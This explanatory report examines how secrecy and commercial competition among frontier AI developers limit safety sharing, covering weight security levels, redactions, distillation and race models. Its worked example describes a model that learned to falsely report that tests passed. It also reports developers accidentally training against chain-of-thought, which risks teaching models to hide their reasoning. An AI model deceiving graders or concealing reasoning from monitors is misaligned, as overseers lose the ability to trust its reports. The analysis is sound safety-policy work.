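# How secrecy and commercial competition limit safety coordination among frontier AI developers

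## The information that safety coordination depends on

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Safety coordination is any arrangement in which they share findings about how models can cause harm, test models with common methods, adopt common standards or accept common limits on what they build. These companies build similar models in similar ways, so a fault that one company finds in its model quite likely exists in the others' models too. But describing a fault well enough for another company to act on it often means revealing how the model was made, which developers guard closely.

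Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceX's AI business) and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, instead defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

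A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until they turn inputs into useful outputs, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. In October 2026, the strongest of these open-weight models at cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it matched the scores that the best closed-weight models had reached six to seven months earlier. This roughly indicates how short a lead the companies that keep their weights private are protecting.

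Training details are information about the data, computing resources (compute), algorithms and training methods a developer used to make a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader, often another language model, scores the attempts. Training then strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A competitor can also recover part of a model's ability without its weights or training details through distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

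A safety finding is a result about how a model can cause harm, evade oversight or help a criminal, or about a method that prevents this. Many findings concern jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Others report whether a model has a dangerous ability, and these depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out everything a model can do. For example, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Another developer therefore learns little from hearing that a model failed a test unless it also learns how hard the testers tried.

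### Four levels of coordination

Publishing a finding is the easiest form of coordination, because one company can do it alone and can choose what to leave out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports joint work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favored. Other developers that use graders can read this result and have reason to care about it.

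When frontier AI developers exchange findings in confidence, they do so with competitors. Six companies do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, under a March 2025 agreement. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the companies first had to settle which kinds of information the agreement covers and what recipients may use them for.

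Testing by a common method requires more of the companies, which have to agree on what to measure and how hard to push the model, and then accept being compared. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies have been planning their own safety standards body, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI calculated its own scores on text from its codebase, which competitors presumably do not have, so much work remains before perplexity can serve as a common measure.

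Accepting a common limit is the hardest form of coordination, because a company has to give something up and believe that its competitors are doing the same. Pachocki's proposal included such a limit. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each developer would commit not to cross a set level of the measure until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Proposals of this kind are called pacing. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve, but he named three drawbacks of using the measure as the basis for a limit. Within two weeks, two rivals had each published a series of numbers that developers rarely share, but the limit was still a proposal.

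These steps are ordered by how hard it is to reach agreement, not by how much each one exposes. For instance, a working jailbreak is easier to share with a competitor's security team than to publish, because publication also reaches the people who would use it.

### What each kind of information is worth, and to whom

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines a similar question about states. It judges areas of safety research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. It rates shared protocols and verification methods as less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations, largely because a protocol can codify what all parties already know. The table below applies the same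 kind of rating to companies and adds the benefit to safety, which the paper does not assess. The ratings are judgments, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Kind of information | Help to another developer's safety work | Help to a rival's product | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Medium: others could study this model directly, but would learn less about their own | Very high: the rival can run the model | Very high: the attacker can run it without safeguards |
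| Training compute | Medium: shows the pace of progress and how strongly training pushed on a behaviour | Medium: shows where the developer stands | Low |
| A training method | High if the method causes or cures a fault, otherwise low | Very high | Low, except for attackers able to train models |
| A jailbreak | High: others can try it on their own models at once | Low | Very high until developers fix the weakness |
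| A dangerous-capability result | High: warns of what similar models may do | Low for the score, medium for the elicitation behind it | Low for the score, high for the test materials |
| An incident report | High: gives causes and warning signs | Low, apart from the embarrassment | Medium until the developer closes the gap |
| A safeguard design | High: others can copy it or find its flaws | Low to medium: saves engineering work | Medium to high: shows what to evade |

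The ratings for weights rest on the fact that nobody can take back a copy. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarizes an argument about open-weight models from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that once the weights are out, the developer can no longer revoke access, update guardrails or prevent misuse. Supporters of open weights see the same fact as a strength because no single company controls who uses the model.

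Compute is one of the less sensitive secrets, and perplexity is similar, since it is a single figure that reveals little about how a model was trained. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Using OpenAI's scores for 13 models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity began falling roughly seven times as fast around February 2026, going from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156. That is useful to anyone planning safety work around the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* discloses slightly more, with figures on how the company allocates its compute.

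*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that when a developer describes its monitoring and stress tests, outside experts can spot weaknesses in its safeguards and the developer can improve them. But these disclosures can also create security problems, and a developer whose stress tests went badly has an obvious motive to withhold the results. The paper suggests sharing more sensitive details, such as how much autonomy internal models have, only with trusted third parties.

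The risk in sharing information about jailbreaks is almost entirely that attackers will use it. Learning about a vulnerability in a rival's model does almost nothing to help a company improve its own product, which probably helps explain why jailbreaks are among the first things the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to exchange. Information about training methods is of little use to an ordinary attacker but very useful to a competitor. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) noted that research ideas, results, datasets and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans and technical infrastructure.

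### One finding, taken apart

Suppose a developer changes its reinforcement learning so that the grader reads a model's summary of its work instead of the work itself. Grading costs less, so the developer can train on far more tasks, and the model gets better at programming. Some weeks later, the staff notice that the model reports that tests passed when it never ran them. The new grading rewarded deception, so the model learned to deceive its graders.

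The developer can freely describe the symptom: what the model claimed, what it had actually done, and how often the two differed. Like an incident report, this gives a competitor something to look for. The developer can also share most of the check that caught the deception, though this reveals something about how it monitors its models. It can explain the general cause in one sentence by saying that the grader rewarded claims it had no way to verify. That explanation conveys most of the warning while revealing little about how the developer trains its models, and a competitor can use it to check its own graders for the same flaw.

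The developer cannot explain exactly what went wrong without revealing an improvement, because the change that caused the problem also made training cheaper and the model better. It also cannot say how many tasks it took for the deception to appear without disclosing something about the scale of its training. If the developer fixed the problem by going back to the old grader, it can say so without giving anything away, but a better grader would be a new training method that might be commercially valuable. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings are used to train the model, as a safety technique that also improved performance.

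So the competitor learns that the fault exists and where to look for it, but not whether its own training has passed the point where the fault appears. It also cannot repeat the experiment to check that the developer identified the right cause.

OpenAI discovered that in some of its reinforcement learning the graders could see the models' chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Safety staff read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model that is penalized for what it writes there may learn to stop writing it. OpenAI disclosed the error and concluded that it had probably done little damage. Redwood Research, a safety research group, saw an early draft of OpenAI's account and mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI also edited its account to answer Redwood's most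 important questions, but it left out the scale of the reinforcement learning because that was commercially sensitive. The reviewer called this the most important fact missing from the post.

The arithmetic shows why. For the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. The reviewer supposed, for illustration, that seeing the reasoning altered the score in 1% of those, and that the whole run came to ten trillion tokens:

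$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

Multiplying these figures gives 1.5 billion tokens of training under the wrong pressure. OpenAI published the 1.5%, and its evidence could not rule out the 1%, but the ten trillion is an outsider's guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the result. OpenAI partly got around this by stating that all but one of its experiments on the problem had involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, which gave readers a comparison without revealing the number itself. The reviewer found this comparison compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, but much less so for rarer ones, such as whether a model occasionally mentions a wish for power.

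Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger share of its training, affecting 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the concern that later models that learn from the affected models' reasoning could partly inherit the habit of concealment. Two competitors with separate secret methods had run into the same fault. The symptom and the general cause, which either could safely disclose, were enough to prompt the other to check for it.

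### Three reasons for silence

A developer may withhold a finding for security reasons, because it would help a thief or an attacker; for commercial reasons, because it would help a rival; or for legal reasons, because disclosing it could bring a penalty, a lawsuit or an antitrust claim. People often confuse these reasons, partly because one document can raise all three and partly because security is the most respectable one to give in public.

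Whom a developer would still tell can help show why it is withholding information. If it would brief a competitor's security team but not the public, the reason is security, and a confidential channel largely solves the problem. If it would brief a government tester but not the competitor, the reason is commercial, and a confidential channel between the two companies does little because the competitor is the one the developer wants to keep the information from. If it will tell nobody until its lawyers agree, the reason is legal, and better encryption will not address it.

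In the example above, the exact training change is a commercial secret. A transcript of the model getting past a monitor might be a security matter. Distillation is harder to classify. It is a way of competing, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has said his agency views Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual-property theft, according to Axios.

SB 53 distinguishes fairly well between reasons for withholding information. It requires the larger developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow. The exception for complying with other laws covers information a company is legally forbidden to reveal, but not information it would withhold for fear of being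 sued.

That fear can be strong even where the law is mild. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) doubts that legitimate safety collaboration would break existing antitrust law, but expects the uncertainty to deter companies anyway. Reporting duties can have a similar effect. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring is a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether lying to a grader about test results qualifies. If it does, the developer must report it to the state within 15 days. The report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved, so the developer does not have to disclose its training method. Even so, a company that describes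 the episode to competitors also creates a record that it knew about it, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing can trigger a duty to report.

Some safety work goes unpublished without any such motive. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why laboratories keep safety results internal, guesses that most unpublished work stays inside because writing it up takes time and the results are incremental. Commercial gain, public relations and worries about regulators are further reasons. Whatever the reason, other teams repeat the work or advance capabilities without it.

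## Why weights and training details are kept secret, and what this withholds from safety work

The security case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Capable attackers want to do this, and every additional person or computer with access gives them another way to get the weights, so a developer should limit access as much as it can. Developers apply the same reasoning to training details, where it is weaker, and sometimes to safety findings, where most of it does not apply.

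### The argument, premise by premise

Most of a developer's controls on a commercial model are outside the weights, so someone with a stolen copy escapes them and can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Theft is also far cheaper than training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND, compares the costs of training and running a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

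Public evidence that capable attackers are after frontier weights is harder to find, because successful state operations tend to stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Developers' security efforts provide some evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, when the security team judged that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. A company in a close commercial race probably wouldn't give up that much development time just to appear serious about security.

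The risk from adding people grows quickly. Suppose that each person who can copy the weights has a one in a thousand chance per year of leaking them, whether through bribery, carelessness or a stolen password. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak in a year among *n* people is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

which is about 2% for 20 people and 63% for 1,000. The one in a thousand is only an illustration, and real risks are not independent, since one badly configured server can expose everyone at once. Still, the calculation shows why RAND treats cutting the number of people with access as a critical step against insiders. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from unpatched software to armed break-ins. Contractors count as extra people too. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how developers protect their internal models, an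 unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that the company had given to a contractor.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which include training algorithms and methods but not data or compute. These can be harder to contain than weights, which fill terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers. A training method may fit into a few sentences, and it exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the researchers' workshop said that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

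A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one. But the thief needs compute, data and engineers to use the method, so a criminal gang can do little with a recipe for pretraining. Some techniques that need fewer resources, such as fine-tuning and prompting methods, could help small teams get more out of publicly available models. For most training methods, though, the main concern is theft by states and other developers. Because those developers are also competitors, the security and commercial reasons for secrecy begin to overlap.

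### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same attacker classes to set security levels for training methods, and their newer framework adds limits on staff. The table shows the attacker classes and these limits together.

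| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | New limits on what staff may know or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Little beyond ordinary access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Formal compartments with access lists and separate non-disclosure agreements |
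| 4 | Leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption between compartments, review of publications, strict travel rules |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No one works in two top compartments, and no one works on protected methods remotely |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly level 3, which would leave them exposed to the more capable state groups. This is an outsider's estimate, because nobody states these levels publicly, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. It may be generous. In March 2026 Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview early through a misconfigured publishing system, and later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Brass-Gershovich's experts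 thought that even amateurs could exploit misconfigurations, so a company can have many level 3 defences and still fail at level 1.

There are also signs of progress towards level 4. According to the same essay, Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on some systems and limits how fast data can leave its network. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out, which gives the security team time to notice. But this limit does not protect a training method short enough to fit in an email.

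Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level if others don't because, it argues, if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which discusses an earlier version of the policy, found that Anthropic was then the only company saying it wanted to protect against states. That aim is now largely a recommendation to the whole industry. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers of advanced models to have strong weight security as part of a proposed law.

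The policy also says that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to protect their weights from one another. If so, safety coordination would reduce the need for secrecy, though each company would still have to guard against everyone outside the agreement.

### The need-to-know rule inside a company

Under the need-to-know rule, people get only the information their task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base the protection of training methods on this rule, because a company can't protect an idea just by securing a server. At level 2 the rule is an informal habit. At level 3 the company divides sensitive information into named compartments, lists who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them. At level 4 the operating system stops even a privileged user in one compartment from reading another's files.

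Developers already use versions of this. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared office space.

Such rules are awkward for safety staff. At the developer whose new grader taught its model to lie about running tests, a safety researcher looking for the cause would want the grader's design, the training tasks, the model's transcripts and the monitoring logs. These could easily belong to four different compartments. At level 3, the researcher could ask to join each access list, though this would cause some delay. At level 5, if these were top compartments, no single person could see all four. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognize that such separation is particularly hard for AI research, which often combines ideas from several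 areas. Investigating a fault may be the worst case, because researchers have to justify their need for information before they know whether it matters.

The rule also restricts what they can discuss outside the company. Participants in the RAND workshop were especially worried about leaks through casual conversations and conference presentations, which are also common ways for safety researchers at different companies to learn what others are seeing. Level 4 adds reviews of publications and social media posts, and requires staff to report certain relationships. A researcher can still discuss a published result, but might have to avoid follow-up questions about how the company trained the model.

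Some evidence so far suggests that secrecy hinders outsiders more than a company's own staff. When Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), it kept them available to its technical employees generally. This evidence comes from one document at one company and predates the security effort of 2026.

Compartments can also help safety. Anthropic's policy recommends them as a defence against AI models that might sabotage their developer, and against malicious employees up to and including the chief executive. An AI assistant with access to the whole codebase is itself a risk to secrecy, because it may show an employee something from a compartment that the employee can't enter. But protection against theft can make other threats harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, discuss attackers who secretly tamper with a model so that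 it serves their interests, and recommend auditing both the training data and the weights. Auditors need to look across compartments to do this. Up to level 4, a developer could clear a small team to do so, but the strictest form of level 5 would rule it out.

### How disclosure shrank

In 2020 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the main sources of its training data. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 omitted both, along with the architecture, hardware, training compute and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which omission. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. OpenAI also said it planned to give further details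 to outside parties who could advise on whether the scientific value of openness outweighed these concerns.

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton began measuring disclosure later that year. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they publish about how they build a model, how it works and how people use it. The first edition covered ten companies, and according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the best scores ranged from 47 to 54 out of 100. The average was 37 in that edition, rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

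The fall partly reflects a harder test, because the 2025 edition added new indicators. It also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Comparing companies within the same year is more informative. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index scored in the middle. Its researchers suggest this is because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. IBM sells models and still describes them in detail, but it has less of a lead in capabilities to protect than OpenAI or Anthropic.

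Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted their own reports to the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025, but the Index team had to prepare the reports for Anthropic and xAI.

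A company with a low score can still say a good deal about danger, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity content, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which it had previously missed. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), discusses an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. At least at Anthropic, then, the public can learn a good deal about what models do but little about how the company made them. Other developers often need the information about how a model was made to judge whether their own training will produce the same fault.

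### Distillation and hidden reasoning

A developer can keep its weights and training methods secret, but it still has to sell the model's outputs, and a competitor can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. If the competitor also gets the chain of thought, its model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the final answers.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how valuable those reasoning steps are. It trained small open-weight models on about 800,000 samples, most of them containing reasoning from its large model R1. One of the small models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 9.3%. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but a competitor with access to the same kind of text could do the same.

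When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary instead. It gave both competitive advantage and safety as reasons. A company that shows the reasoning to customers will want it to be polite and free of embarrassing content, but training for that carries the same risk of concealment as letting graders see the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning removes some of the pressure to train it this way.

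This argument supports keeping raw reasoning from ordinary customers, but it is a much weaker reason to keep it from outside safety researchers, who could look for signs that a model recognizes a test, plans to deceive someone or is trying to fool its grader. A summary can easily leave out the one sentence that reveals this. Researchers can read the full reasoning of open-weight models, but these are some months behind the frontier and were trained differently, so it is uncertain how well the findings carry over. For closed models, outsiders mostly depend on what the developer chooses to report.

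Anthropic also makes a security case against distillation. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and foreign laboratories could pass the copied abilities on to military and surveillance systems. The first point seems right, since imitating a model's programming ability does not require imitating its refusals. But defences against distillation also stop a start-up that only wants a cheaper coding assistant, so they protect revenue whether or not there is a security threat. They can also affect research. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-use model, does not respond to prompts related to distillation, according to *Behold Mythos!*. If the block is that broad, it would inconvenience people studying whether a student model inherits its teacher's faults.

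Developers have begun to act jointly against distillation. They could also limit the harm to safety work from hiding their models' reasoning. They could show the reasoning to vetted researchers under a confidentiality agreement, or publish samples once a model is out of date and less worth copying. Published samples would come too late to warn anyone about the current model, but they would let outsiders check the developer's claims about the old one.

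### How far the argument reaches

The case for keeping weights secret is weaker for safety findings. A description of a model lying to its grader can't be run as a model can, few attackers would want it, and sharing it does little harm. The case still applies to a working jailbreak, or to the elicitation methods used to test whether a model can help make weapons.

Developers already restrict access to their weights while sharing information about attacks. In 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to its weights and published its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, partly to help other developers recognize similar misuse on their own platforms.

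Readers still have trouble telling whether a redaction protects security or commercial interests. Anthropic said it redacted text from its pilot risk report if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Redactions made for either reason look the same to readers. The company did let METR, an independent evaluation group, read the full text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a later report, raised no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was using security as a pretext, at least in that section. Developers could easily go further and label each redaction with the reason for it, as SB 53 already requires in part.

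In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term for risks that arise when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He distinguishes several types, including specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus; general ideas that can be dangerous even without the details; and attention hazards, where the danger lies in pointing people towards something they could already have found. A jailbreak resembles specific data, and a new training method resembles a general idea. An announcement that models have become good at finding software flaws may be an attention hazard. The classification helps identify how a finding could be dangerous, but someone still has to weigh that danger against the harm of leaving defenders uninformed.

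*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers openness about safety techniques plausibly beneficial in the short and long term. Bostrom was more worried about openness around source code, science, and possibly capabilities, because it could tighten the race. A developer with a comfortable lead can accept the delay a safety measure causes, but one with rivals close behind may not be able to. This is probably the best argument for keeping training methods secret, and it does not depend on the risk of theft.

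The argument works only if the leader has a large enough lead and chooses to use it for safety. Anthropic's refusal to commit to SL4 unilaterally suggests that even a leading company may feel unable to accept much delay. Secrecy does little for safety if it preserves a lead of a few months that the company then uses to release its next product. But publishing everything would leave even less room for delay, so the argument's weakness in practice is not a reason to disclose training methods.

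In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publication helps defenders more than attackers. They considered whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and could use it, as well as whether publication would prompt people to look for a solution, whether an effective one exists and how easily it can spread. They warned AI researchers against simply adopting the norms of computer security, where disclosure often works because a software company can issue a patch. Some harmful uses of AI can't be fixed this way. For example, no patch can stop people from being fooled by a convincing fake.

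Their warning applies less to many of the findings that frontier developers hold. A developer that keeps its weights private can fix a jailbreak centrally for every customer, much as a software company issues a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe were also writing about publication, not confidential messages between developers.

By these criteria, the finding about the grader should be shared, because attackers could do little with it and other developers can act on it without waiting for anyone else.

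## Why competing firms share too little about safety

A developer has little security reason to hide the finding about its grader from competitors, but it may have a commercial one. A developer that shares a safety finding bears all of the commercial cost, while most of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public.

### When sharing pays

A developer that cares only about profit will share a finding with a rival if

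$$p \times H > L$$

Here *p* is the reduction in the probability of an accident at the rival, *H* is the harm the accident would do to the developer sharing the finding, and *L* is the commercial lead that developer gives up by sharing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a finding that would cut the risk of an accident at a rival by two percentage points. The accident would cost the developer $2 billion, because customers would trust all AI products less and governments would restrict them, so sharing the finding is worth $40 million to the developer. If sharing also gives up a lead worth $60 million, the developer loses $20 million overall, so it stays silent. But if the accident would do $20 billion of harm to society, sharing would be worth $400 million to society. Sharing would also cost society less than $60 million, since the rival gains much of what the developer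 loses.

*H* can be small because the rival's customers might move to the developer after an accident. For a minor accident, it may even be negative. *L* depends on how much the developer reveals. Describing how a model lied to its grader costs almost nothing, so it can be worthwhile even if it barely reduces the rival's risk. Explaining the new grading method, however, might cost far more than $60 million.

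Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more to lose from silence. Suppose the rival also makes findings, each worth $50 million to the developer, and will stop sharing them for good if the developer holds anything back. The developer then keeps sharing if

$$\delta V > L - pH$$

where *V* is the value of one of the rival's findings and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to the next exchange relative to the current one. With these figures, any δ above 0.4 is enough. But δ falls if the developer expects the race to be over soon, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* warns that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once.

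Reputation can help too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which customers may discover that a company has ignored safety precautions, and the company then earns nothing from the market. In the example above, a 5% chance of exposure would outweigh the $20 million saved by silence if exposure cost the developer more than $400 million. But outsiders rarely learn that a company has withheld a finding, so reputation probably discourages unsafe products more than it discourages silence.

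Liability mostly makes a company pay for its own accidents, so it gives the company more reason to want its rivals' safety findings but not much more reason to share its own. In principle, a rival could pay for a finding. If an accident would cost the rival $5 billion, the finding is worth $100 million to it, far more than the $20 million the developer needs to break even on sharing. But the rival can't judge the finding's value without seeing it, and once it has, it no longer needs to pay. Liability for withholding a known danger would give the developer a direct reason to disclose it, though fear of lawsuits can also discourage disclosure.

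A threat to the whole industry raises *H*. With the figures above, sharing is worthwhile if a rival's accident would cost the developer more than $3 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the conflict between the company's safety mission and its commercial growth. A rival's accident that cut this value by 1% would cost $3.8 billion, enough to make sharing worthwhile. The risk of a severe accident is therefore a good commercial reason to share, at least for a company that thinks its finding would make one less likely. But if several companies have the same finding, each can leave the sharing to the others.

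### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition can also affect how much safety each developer chooses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

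A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing its own safety level alone. With two teams, the result depends on what they know:

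- **If neither team knows anyone's capability**, including its own, each has a one in two chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But the cut also adds ε/2 to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. These balance when *s* = µ/2*e*.
- **If each team knows only its own capability**, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). Weak teams take the most risk, and the stronger team always wins.
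- **If both capabilities are public**, the gap between them, Δ, sets the leader's safety level. The weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, or concede and receive (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can afford only enough safety to make these equal, so *s* = Δ/*e*.

In each case safety stops at 1. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

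| What the teams know | µ = 1.5, *e* = 1 | Half the enmity: µ = 1.5, *e* = 0.5 | Twice the weight on skill: µ = 3, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% | 15% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% | 30% |

These numbers show why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous, though they are not forecasts. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, so a risky winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams that are almost level will both take large risks. If skill matters a lot, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so public information is more dangerous. But when enmity is lower, public information can be safer, as the middle column shows.

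More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first column rise to between 70% and 75%.

### What later models change

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the probability that a state with score $k_i$ beats one with score $k_j$ is

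$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

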